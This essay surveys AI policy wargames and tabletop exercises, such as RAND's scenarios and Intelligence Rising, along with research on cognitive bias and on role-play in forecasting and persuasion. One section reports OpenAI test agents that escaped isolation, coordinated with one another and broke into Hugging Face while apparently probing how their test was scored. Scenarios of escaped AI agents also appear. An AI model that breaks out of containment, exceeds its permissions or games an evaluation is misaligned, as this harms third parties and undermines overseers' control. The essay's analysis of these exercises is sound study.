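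A good reason to repeat an exercise is that a new group may notice a gap that earlier groups missed. If each group has a 1 in 4 chance of noticing a particular gap, the chance that at least one group notices it is 68 per cent after four sessions (1 − 0.75⁴) and 94 per cent after ten. This assumes that the groups think independently, which is more likely if they have different backgrounds. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In one session, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts, who may know less about a treasury secretary's powers.

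A second scenario, "Cyber Surprise", concerns a sudden Chinese advantage. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, RAND ran six sessions in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it.

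Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or use their remaining access before they lost it. They had no reliable information about how capable the system was, or how far American ones had progressed. Their willingness to escalate is worrying, but they could recommend sabotage knowing that nobody would retaliate after the two-hour session. The sessions show that the argument for striking first comes easily to such people, but not how often a real committee would accept it.

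The six sessions that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* show how an organiser could get opposing recommendations from the same scenario by inviting different people. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Players who thought falling behind China was the greater danger wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

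### Pandemics, jobs and European governments

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. A government could act on that priority without settling any argument about AI, since early warning also helps against natural outbreaks.

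RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers the 26 games on economic disruption. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could eliminate jobs faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Players also saw that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but that the United States could lose ground if it slowed down, and they found no easy answer. RAND recommends that legislators authorise emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses pass a set level. Its researchers used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from these games, then checked the results.

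RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers another seven games, which begin with a Chinese propaganda campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and end in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players concluded that the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. Because that audience existed only in the scenario, the finding is the players' opinion, which researchers would have to test on real people.

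RAND's report on loss of control draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, in five scenarios that range from a cyber crisis to energy on the Korean Peninsula. Another RAND report covers 17 games played between October 2025 and February 2026 that were held or set in Europe. The two counts probably overlap, since the loss-of-control report also includes Cyber Surprise and a scenario about European energy. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives the total only as "hundreds" of simulations.

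Three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France produced more specific results. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions, in each of which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for cyberattacks. The government had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The government also had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous the model was. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, and the government lost what leverage it had.

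The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. This recommendation is better supported than most from RAND's games, because the officials had just lost time themselves for lack of thresholds and weren't only predicting that a government would.

### From anecdotes to experiments

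Most of these games explore a problem or look for new options. Smith and colleagues plan to extend their exercise beyond these purposes. They may let some future groups trace the cyberattack quickly, which would make the exercise an alternative conditions game in Bartels's scheme. They may also have groups criticise response plans written beforehand, which would make it closer to an evaluation game.

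War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for analytic wargames designed like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions for statistical tests. That would take many players. Suppose 60 per cent of groups recommend retaliating against China when they can't trace the attack, and 30 per cent when they can. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, RAND would need about 42 sessions of each version. With ten players per session, that is 840 people, many of whom should be senior officials. The organisers would also have to keep each version of the scenario unchanged between sessions. Smith and colleagues made small changes between their four sessions to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible when looking for gaps but makes the groups harder to compare.

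### Whether exercises leave people better prepared

An organisation that only wants to prepare can learn from a single session. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for a four-hour exercise about an attack on an AI system. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, the exercise was meant to help the agency write a guide to sharing information and coordinating the response to such attacks. The exercise could improve the guide without changing any participant's opinion of AI.

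It is harder to show that exercises improve the response to a real emergency. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviews the research on such exercises. Participants commonly reported knowing more and feeling more confident afterwards, but there was much less evidence about how their organisations performed in real emergencies.

Confidence is an awkward measure for an exercise meant to find faults. Suppose a hospital's staff rate their readiness for a pandemic at 7 out of 10. During an exercise they discover that half the numbers on the emergency phone list no longer work, and their rating drops to 4. Once somebody corrects the list, the hospital is better prepared than before, although its staff are less confident. An easier scenario might have raised the rating to 9 and left the list uncorrected.

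Organisers can measure other things, such as response time and whether staff alert the right people. One firm in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, whose interviewees mostly deal with cyberattacks on companies, suggests these measures and advises organisers to decide beforehand what will count as success. The hospital could time how long it takes to reach every department head, then repeat the test without notice six months later. A fall from three hours to 40 minutes would be a real improvement in one part of its response, though organisers would still know little about whether the hospital had enough ventilators.

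Preparation can also benefit the organisation that does it more than the public. According to the October 2026 Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, the AI companies' private exercises mostly assume a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. Yet the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. Such an exercise might prepare a company much better for congressional hearings without making an attack any less likely. Axios doesn't describe how the companies run the exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment, so other sessions may well deal with prevention.

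### How a message spoils the evidence

Suppose an organiser wants health ministers to understand that delay kills. She sets a rule that each week of delay doubles the number of deaths, and has an actor playing an exhausted nurse phone the players between rounds. By the third round, they are closing schools within minutes. They may have learned something true and important. But if the organiser then reports that ministers act quickly in a pandemic, she is mostly describing the effect of that rule and the nurse's calls.

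A researcher would want to know what the ministers do without this pressure, and would have to accept any outcome. One group might contain the outbreak in the first round and leave reassured. The researcher could still write an interesting paper about how they did it, but the exercise would have failed for someone who hoped to alarm them.

The same problem affects any game whose rules favour one lesson. In Intelligence Rising, for instance, governments that regulate late get into trouble partly because the designers built the game that way. Recruitment can have a similar effect. RAND invited some officials because they had shown an interest in AI, and such people may take an AI crisis more seriously than their colleagues would.

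In practice, few organisations separate inquiry from persuasion. RAND used its exercises on information warfare partly to help build a national consensus on strategy, and it presents the AI games as a way to prepare the players and inform policy. *What Extraordinary Games Are Actually About* (2025), from CNA, the research organisation where Perla and McGrady worked, includes both "uncovering unknowns" and "socializing abstract problems and solutions".

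Removing emotional content from an exercise wouldn't necessarily produce better data. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at RAND, compares nuclear games that two of its divisions developed in the early 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. The history attributes the difference mainly to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. If that is right, the mathematicians' game made nuclear war look easier to start because it left out the dread that a real president would probably feel. But the players also came from different professions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of emotion.

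An organiser can make a scenario frightening without building in a right answer. The exhausted nurse's call might belong in a study of ministers' decisions, because real ministers get such calls. The doubling rule is harder to defend unless it is based on what is known about the disease.

### Serving both aims in one event

People who want exercises to serve both purposes reply that one event can inform researchers and teach players if the organisers declare their aims. Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the consulting firm Booz Allen, told Hurley that he begins by asking clients why they want an exercise. A written answer lets others judge the results. For example, if the aim was to show officials the danger of an AI race, readers will know not to treat the number of races as a forecast.

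The organiser can also record the players' decisions before anyone lectures them, and keep the lesson for the debrief. The organiser may also need to wait until then to say what the lesson is about, because people who hear at the start that an exercise is about the danger of racing will probably race less, or race on purpose to make the point. Some officials may resent finding out later, so the organiser could say at the start that the session has a teaching aim and promise to explain it at the end.

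RAND's two-turn format would suit this compromise because the second crisis is written in advance. Researchers could use the first turn to study what players do when they don't know what is coming, and every group would then face the same catastrophe in the second. But players would have less reason to feel responsible for a catastrophe that happens whatever they decide, and advocates of embodiment think this sense of responsibility is much of what makes an exercise persuasive.

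## The sceptical case: do players learn something true?

Sceptics object that an exercise would persuade people just as well if its scenario were wrong. After playing through a simulated AI race for four hours, a player remembers in detail how everyone lost. An equally skilful designer could have written an exercise in which AI progress stalls and the governments that panicked look foolish, and the same player might have found that convincing too. In either case, a vivid memory of one story that somebody else chose is not evidence that it will happen.

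### Why a detailed story feels likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. This often works, because common things are usually easy to remember. It fails when something is easy to remember for another reason, for example because they recently acted it out. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, many players will think outbreaks are more likely after taking part in a staged one. The exercise gives them no reason to think so, since the organiser would have staged it however likely outbreaks were.

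*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) described a second error, the conjunction effect, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. One group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, which cannot be right, because any future with both events also includes the suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

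An exercise contains many such reasons. Suppose an exercise is based on the following invented story, in which each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| A company automates most of its own AI research | 80% |
| A rival government finds out | 64% |
| Its spies steal the system | 51% |
| The two governments race instead of negotiating | 41% |
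| One of them deploys a stronger system before testing it properly | 33% |
| That system escapes human control | 26% |

If each of the six steps has an 80 per cent chance, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, but a listener who accepts each step may well leave thinking that the story will probably happen. The result depends heavily on the chance of each step, rising to 53 per cent if each is 90 per cent likely and falling below 5 per cent if each is 60 per cent likely.

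Playing the story probably makes the conjunction error harder to notice. If the scenario opens after the theft, the players never have to consider whether the first three steps were likely, and by the end they have watched the remaining steps happen. Schoemaker hoped that scenario planners could use the conjunction effect to make overconfident managers take other futures seriously. In a role-play with one ending, the same error may replace players' overconfidence in the future they expected with overconfidence in the one they played.

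But this argument is a stronger reason to doubt the story than to doubt the risk. Suppose there are five mutually exclusive routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance. The chance of some catastrophe is then 25 per cent, even though any particular story about it is probably false. A player may therefore be right to leave the exercise worried about AI, but one who leaves worried mainly about Chinese spies may go on to spend the whole security budget on one route out of five.

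### Where the designer's beliefs come in

The designers of Intelligence Rising have been unusually open about how they shaped the game, so it is easier to examine than most. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they made AI advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. The faster pace also kept the political situation familiar, since less time passed in the game. The designers didn't mean to convince anyone that this pace was accurate. But it is hard for a player to learn that AI might surprise us without also picking up a rough sense of when.

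The choice of roles determines whose actions matter. A game with two governments and two large companies will produce stories about superpowers and large companies. The technology tree leads up to radically transformative AI, so the designers have settled before play begins how far AI can go, which experts dispute. In 2023 they added a second tree, based on scholarly research, that sets out policies for governing advanced AI. This gives players better options than they might invent themselves, but it also shows them which policies the designers consider worth having.

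The outcome of a game can also depend on who facilitates it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising differed slightly in how they handled some decisions, including what happens when a government nationalises a company and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. The second can determine whether the world ends. If one facilitator gives a team's system an 80 per cent chance of being safe, based on its safety research, and another gives it 50 per cent, about two in ten such deployments will end in disaster under the first and five in ten under the second. Each group of players will see only its own result. In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues tried to limit the problem by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy. That helps with factual errors, but much less with questions on which researchers disagree.

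The same few people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the study of them. They also recruit new facilitators through their own professional networks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose all this. They add that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and acknowledge "pushing narratives in particular directions", sometimes unintentionally. The players tended to be young, well educated and well off, and many groups heard about the game by word of mouth.

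The facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI after watching dozens of games whose rules they had written. They may have learned something real about how people behave in a race, or they may have been seeing the assumptions they had built into the rules. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, which is presumably one reason the facilitators would like other teams, in other parts of the world, to build their own AI role-plays and compare the results. A pattern that appeared under several sets of rules, written by people who disagree about AI, would be much harder to dismiss.

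The facilitators also report that players usually arrive fairly confident about how AI will develop, and that the game makes them appreciate how uncertain it is. If so, players aren't simply swapping their own story for the designers', which counts against the sceptics' account. But this is again the facilitators' impression, and a sceptic would want to see the players' estimates.

### Can role-players predict real decisions?

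Advocates have a better reply, which is to cite studies that compare role-players' decisions with what happened in real disputes. If players only acted out the designer's beliefs, their decisions should match the real outcomes no more often than the guesses of people who had just read the same description.

Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) opens with the experience of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Before the government split up a competitor in 1999, Contact's executives played the managers of the rival firms in a series of simulated electricity markets. Their behaviour in the simulations differed so much from how they thought the market would and should behave that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future". Sceptics fear that players will come away believing something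 false, but in this case the executives were unwilling to believe a result that turned out to be true.

One company's regrets are weak evidence, so Green compared methods on six real conflicts, disguised or obscure enough that almost nobody recognised them. The conflicts included a nurses' strike, a dispute over football players' pay and a steel company's decision about new plants. Some participants read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. The role-players, mostly students, each received a part, read the description, and then met and argued in character, often for less than an hour. Afterwards, each group picked the option on the same list that matched its decision.

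The role-players were right in 64 per cent of 158 forecasts, compared with 37 per cent of 99 forecasts by the game theorists and 28 per cent of 207 forecasts made by unaided judgement. Choosing at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

Two commentaries on the study suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green therefore looked for the kinds that game theorists had chosen to forecast, and added three cases in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). He also left out one of the original six, about a drug company deciding what to do with a dangerous product, because the role-play didn't represent the people the product might harm. That was the only case in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts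 for the remaining eight cases.

| Dispute | Guessing | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Students' role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and owners divide revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
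| Steel company's managers consider new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses dispute their pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in every row. However, when Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others to predict how the methods would do, the median prediction was higher for game theorists (50 per cent) than for role-play (40 per cent).

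Expertise doesn't seem to make people much better at forecasting decisions in conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and the more experienced experts were no more accurate than the less experienced ones.

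*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested the common advice that negotiators should put themselves in the other person's shoes. In the study, 27 postgraduates at a naval college and 103 business students thought through how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, then forecast the decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the business students 33 per cent, against 28 per cent for guessing. Groups of novices who played the parties and dealt with one another were right 60 per cent of the time. A person thinking alone has to imagine how the union will react to an offer and how management will respond to that reaction, whereas players in a role-play actually react to one another and may get annoyed and walk out.

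### Doubts about the forecasting studies

The evidence is smaller than the number of forecasts suggests. We can learn a great deal about the nurses' dispute from twenty-two groups playing it, but a general claim about role-play rests on a sample of eight or nine conflicts. Green calls eight a small sample, though he calculates that role-play would beat game theorists in all eight by luck only about four times in a thousand. We can't infer from that calculation whether the eight resemble other conflicts.

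The researchers also had a stake in role-play. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected 119 of the 158 role-plays in the 2002 study, covering four of its six conflicts. Armstrong then reviewed the study favourably in *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), stressing that role-play had half the error of unaided judgement. Green maintains in his reply to the commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), that none of their concerns threatens the conclusion. He may well be right, but a replication by people with no such stake would be more persuasive than another paper by him or Armstrong.

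The comparison also isn't entirely even. In the steel company case, people using unaided judgement took 15 minutes on average, while some of the role-players took an hour, so part of the role-players' advantage might come from spending longer on the problem. But the game theorists spent nearly 40 minutes on each case, and those who took longer did no better.

Role-play may not be the only way to improve on guesswork, either. Innovations Report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes structured analogies, a method in which experts recall similar past situations and analyse how they turned out. It cut forecasting errors by 39 per cent when the experts could think of at least two such situations, while role-play cut them by 47 per cent. This is encouraging for scenario planners, but less so for those who study global catastrophes, because good analogies may be hard to find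 for risks such as the loss of control of advanced AI.

For communication, though, the most awkward result is how often role-players were wrong. An audience normally plays only once, and at 62 per cent accuracy, almost four groups in ten act out a decision that the real parties didn't make, with no way of knowing it. In the telephone company case, six of the ten groups got it wrong. Green got the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts by combining the groups' decisions, which is a good reason to repeat an exercise before drawing conclusions from it, rather than trust one group's result.

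### From pay disputes to catastrophes

Even if role-play forecasts ordinary disputes as well as Green found, there are several reasons to doubt that it forecasts unprecedented catastrophes equally well.

Green's players received an accurate account of a dispute that had already begun. Neutral but informed observers wrote the descriptions, and for two cases Green also consulted the people involved. The players only had to work out what the parties would do next. In a game set in 2032, the account of the situation is a forecast too, with all the problems of the six-step story. Suppose the story's six steps have a 26 per cent chance of happening and, if they do happen, players have a 62 per cent chance of deciding as real governments would. The chance that events reach that point and governments then decide as the players did is only about 16 per cent.

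They also forecast a single decision, from a list that contained the right answer. Players in an AI exercise make dozens of decisions without such a list, and each decision changes the next. If three decisions in a row each had a 62 per cent chance of matching reality, all three would match 24 per cent of the time.

Some important factors aren't decisions, so players can't forecast them by role-playing. For example, whether a new AI system obeys its instructions depends on the system itself.

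Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises organisers to match the real situation in its important respects and to choose players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Students role-playing a pay dispute can draw on their own experience of feeling underpaid, but nobody has experience of advising a president who has just learned that an AI system is smarter than the cabinet.

The dispute over the Euphrates is the closest of Green's cases to a catastrophe. By 1975 Syria had built a dam and begun filling its reservoir. Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both countries had troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them together. Nine of ten student groups role-playing the dispute reached the real decision, which gives some reason to trust role-play about crises between governments. But quarrels over water and threats of war are very old, and even people who only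 read the description predicted the decision correctly half the time.

### Students, officials and assigned roles

Most exercises rely on stand-ins, so it matters whether students decide as experienced people would. Green's studies contain two small checks on this. In eight of the groups given the steel company case, he cast "natural leaders" as chairman and students good at quantitative analysis in the technical roles. Five of those eight groups reached the decision that was made in real life, as did five of the other nine.

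For the nurses' dispute, Green recruited ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, and formed two groups. Students had typically taken between 45 minutes and an hour, but the experienced players were still negotiating after an hour and a half, when Green had to stop them. When asked how their negotiations would have ended, both groups named the decision reached in the real dispute. Two groups are far too few to settle anything, but they suggest that students might reach the right outcome while giving a misleading impression of how hard it is to get there. This would matter in an exercise meant to teach officials about treaty negotiations, because the difficulty may be the main thing they need to learn.

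The naval postgraduates in *Role Thinking* don't answer the question, because they forecast alone and didn't play.

Taking a role also changes how a person reads the facts. In an experiment that Green describes, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer (1995) told half their participants that they would be the complainant's lawyer in a dispute, and the other half that they would be the defendant's. Everyone then read the same material and estimated a fair judgment. Each side's estimates and interpretations of the material favoured its own client. In 1961, Richard Cyert, James March and William Starbuck had found that people made different forecasts from the same figures depending on whether they were "cost analysts" or "sales analysts".

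Green told his players to adopt their roles before they read about the conflict, so this bias could affect their reading from the start. That makes sense for forecasting, because real union negotiators are biased too, and a role-play without the bias would predict their behaviour badly. It is a problem if the players are supposed to learn about the risk. Someone who has spent the day playing the head of an AI company will have been reading safety warnings as obstacles, while someone playing a worried scientist will have been reading the same warnings as proof. They might have a realistic quarrel and go home with opposite beliefs about the evidence that neither formed by weighing it.

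### When events resemble the game

By 2024, the pace that Intelligence Rising's designers had exaggerated for effect had proved closer to reality than their honest estimates. The game had also allowed for a boom in AI products, though not specifically for ChatGPT. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that they had built the game around big firms, while start-ups led in developing the most innovative technology, and that it had no good way to represent the rise of companies that let anyone download their models.

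The pace was accurate, but the designers had picked it for its influence on players. Players who believed it in 2020 were right for a bad reason, since a pace chosen that way may be accurate only by chance.

A cyberattack in July 2026 resembled RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, first played in spring 2025, in which escaped AI agents carry out a cyberattack that officials can't at first trace. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of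 them joined the attack.

Anyone who had played RAND's scenario would have found this alarming. In both cases, agents acted together without permission, there was a real victim, and it took time for anyone to identify the attacker. But the agents in the scenario kill 26 people and start taking over factories, whereas METR concluded that the real ones seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

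The incident is some evidence that AI agents can slip out of a test and cooperate in an attack, but its resemblance to the scenario is much weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario. A sceptic who expects AI systems to be erratic and badly supervised, but doesn't expect them ever to seize a factory, could have predicted such a break-in as well as RAND did.

It's also easy to find a scenario that matches real events after they happen. Suppose organisers are running ten different AI scenarios, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of loosely resembling something in next year's news. The chance that at least one will look prophetic is 65 per cent. People will remember that one and forget the rest.

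Most importantly, RAND's analysts wrote the attack, and the game produced only the players' response to it, in particular their dilemma over whether to deter China or ask for its help. To test that response, one would have to compare the players' recommendations with what a real government did when it couldn't tell whether China or a rogue AI had attacked it. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't provide such a comparison.

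### Safeguards

An organiser who takes these objections seriously can start by running a contrasting scenario. A group that has played through a five-year race and lost control of AI could spend the next morning in a world where progress is slow and the main danger is a government that overreacts. If both scenarios feel equally real, the players have learned that this feeling is weak evidence of what will happen. Avin and colleagues were considering versions of their game with less dramatic change, partly because the sped-up timeline put some people off. The drawback of a second scenario is the time it takes, since few ministers will give up another morning. A shorter version is to stop at one turning point, change a single ruling and let the group discuss what would have followed.

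Organisers can also ask players to put numbers on the scenario's premises. Before and after play, each player would privately estimate the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and then the chance of the whole story. Someone who gives each of six steps 80 per cent and the whole story 60 per cent can multiply the steps, get about 26 per cent, and see that the estimates contradict each other. If estimates of the whole story rise during a session that contained no new evidence, the rise is probably due to the scenario's vividness. The numbers will be subjective, but so are the judgements already in the scenario, and putting numbers on them makes them easier for players to dispute.

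Wargamers sometimes use a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to make rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention it as a remedy when players may distrust the facilitator, including when they are too polite to say so. It works best if at least one member disagrees with the organiser about the risk. If the designer of an AI exercise expects catastrophe, someone who doubts that outcome could decide whether the new system escapes and give a written reason for each ruling. This needs more staff and slows the game down, and a white cell drawn from the organiser's friends would add very little.

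The final step is the debrief, which Avin and colleagues already use to tell players that the pace was exaggerated and to collect objections to rulings. They don't report whether a short warning at the end corrects the impressions left by several hours of play. It would probably help to have the players examine the scenario's premises themselves. The facilitator could display the list of premises, ask which ones the ending depended on, and have each player argue, out of role, against the one they found least believable. The player who led the AI company should go first and should argue against a premise that favoured the company.

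## Does the role itself make the difference?

Sceptics and advocates of role-play disagree about whether it teaches accurate lessons, but both assume that playing a part affects people. This is hard to establish because an exercise gives players much more than a role. Suppose twenty officials spend four hours in a pandemic role-play while twenty colleagues hear a half-hour talk about the same outbreak, and the players leave more worried. Playing characters could explain the difference, but so could the longer briefing, the extra time spent on the subject, the arguments with other players or the fright when the second wave arrived.

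To credit the role, a researcher has to vary the role and keep everything else the same. Different comparison groups rule out different explanations.

| Comparison group | What it shares with the players | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| People who read the briefing | Information | Something beyond the facts matters |
| People who watch the session | Information, time and events | Taking part matters |
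| People who discuss and decide the same events as themselves | Information, time, events, discussion and decisions | Taking on a character matters |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study of 43 AI games included none of these groups, so even if the facilitators are right that the game changes minds, the study can't show which part of it does.

### Arguing for a view

Experiments on the effect of playing a role go back to the 1950s, and most are about persuasion. In a 1954 experiment by Janis and King, students gave or listened to talks about how many cinemas would stay open, how much meat would be available and when researchers would find a cure for the common cold. Speakers changed their opinions more than listeners did on two of the topics. On the third they did not, but among the students who changed their minds, those who had spoken tended to become more confident.

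Unlike listeners, speakers had both said the arguments aloud and made some of them up. King and Janis tried to separate these two factors in a 1956 experiment, summarised in Joseph's 1970 thesis, *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*. Three groups received the same message, which said that they would soon have to join the armed forces and would serve a year longer than current draftees. One group read it silently, another read it aloud, and the third read it silently and then gave an improvised talk. Those who read aloud were much more satisfied with their performance, but only the improvisers became significantly more inclined to accept the message. Pride in speaking well therefore didn't seem to have caused the change.

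Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, took the two experiments as clear evidence that people who have to improvise a speech for a view they reject move towards it. Other researchers had trouble with the improvisation part. Joseph lists several failures:

- Stanley and Klausmeier tried to replicate the result in 1957 and could not, even when they analysed people separately by age, sex and initial opinion.
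- Jonson and Stolurow found in 1962 that people who improvised changed less than people who imitated somebody else's improvisation.
- Philip Zimbardo found in 1965 that the quality of the improvisation had no relation to the change in attitude, and suggested that researchers look at effort instead.

The importance of the subject may explain some of the disagreement. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* reports that improvising changed attitudes more than passive exposure did, but only when the issue was important. Military service presumably mattered a lot to people who expected to be drafted. A global catastrophe is important by any standard, but a player who finds it far-fetched may treat it as a minor issue, like the future supply of meat.

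Winning seems to matter too. In 1957 William Scott had 72 people debate against their own opinions, then announced winners he had chosen in advance. The winners moved towards the side they had argued, while the losers didn't change significantly. This is a problem for games in which everybody loses, because a player who argues for a treaty and fails to get one might end up less supportive of treaties than the organiser hoped.

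The sponsor can also change the effect. Janis and Gilmore interviewed 64 male students in 1965 and found that arguing a case shifted attitudes more when the request came from a sponsor working for public welfare than when it came from a blatantly commercial one. An exercise run by an AI company might therefore persuade players less than the same exercise run by a university.

Most people in these experiments argued for a position without playing a character. The experiments therefore provide evidence about self-persuasion, but little evidence about what happens when someone spends a day playing a health minister.

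### Acting as the patient

In 1965, Janis and Leon Mann tested something closer to role-play. They recruited 26 women smokers aged 18 to 23, who they assumed did not know the research was about smoking. Fourteen of them played a patient who learns that she has lung cancer. In five scenes, each woman worried aloud in the waiting room, heard the diagnosis, talked to herself while the doctor phoned for a hospital bed, arranged her admission, and discussed the causes of lung cancer with the doctor. The other twelve listened to a recording of such a session.

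The actors reported far more fear than the listeners, and their attitudes to smoking changed more. Schwartz reports in *A Critical Review and Evaluation of Smoking Control Methods* (1969) that the actors cut their smoking by 10.5 cigarettes a day and the listeners by 4.8. If we take those figures at face value, hearing the story or simply being in a study accounts for nearly half of the actors' reduction, and acting it out accounts for the rest.

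Mann and Janis followed the women for 18 months, and the actors consistently smoked less than the listeners. When the Surgeon General's report on smoking became prominent during that time, both groups cut down further, while an extra group that had neither acted nor listened cut down only temporarily. The session may therefore have made the women more responsive to later news.

Schwartz left Janis and Mann's experiment out of his list of 62 studies of ways to stop smoking because they had not reported how many women quit completely. He cites a finding that half of the smokers who only cut down relapsed within three months, compared with 9 per cent of those who stopped.

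The two groups also differed in more than the role. The actors had a live doctor who looked at them and answered, whereas the listeners heard a tape recording. The women were hardly pretending to be anyone else, since each was a smoker playing a smoker. The result supports first-person involvement in a frightening event, but it doesn't show that playing a stranger, such as a foreign president, would have the same effect.

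In 1967 Mann changed what people acted out. He assigned 64 men and women to one of three roles:

- a lung cancer patient whose doctor advised immediate surgery (fear)
- a tobacco addict whom the doctor tried to shame into stopping (shame)
- someone who argued why smokers should quit (reasoning)

The fear role produced a comparatively large change in the desire to smoke less, the shame role produced a moderate change, and the reasoning role produced very little. Since everyone played a role, role-playing alone cannot explain the larger changes. If people mainly persuade themselves by making arguments, the reasoning group's desire to smoke less should also have changed substantially. But the three groups' later smoking did not differ significantly, although the fear group tended to smoke less.

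Streltzer and Koch repeated the cancer role-play in 1968 with twenty women and ten controls. The players changed their attitudes and smoking more than the controls did. Those who acted opposite a male doctor changed their attitudes more than those who acted opposite a woman of lower status, but they didn't reduce their smoking more. The facilitator who acts opposite the players may affect the attitudes they report, so studies comparing roles should use the same facilitator throughout.

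The role may also suit some players better than others. In 1966, Alan Elms had 80 smokers either act as a non-smoker urging others to quit or listen to someone who did. Among the male actors, attitude change had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on a scale of empathic fantasy, roughly the ability to imagine being someone with a different attitude. Among male listeners, the correlation was 0.18. Squaring these correlations shows that fantasy scores could account for about 48 per cent of the variation in attitude change among the actors and 3 per cent among the listeners. Elms had tried several personality scales and only this one mattered, so the 0.69 may overstate the relationship. But the result fits the suspicion that a role works through the player's imagination, and that an unimaginative player would gain as much from listening to a recording as from acting.

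### Players, observers and talkers

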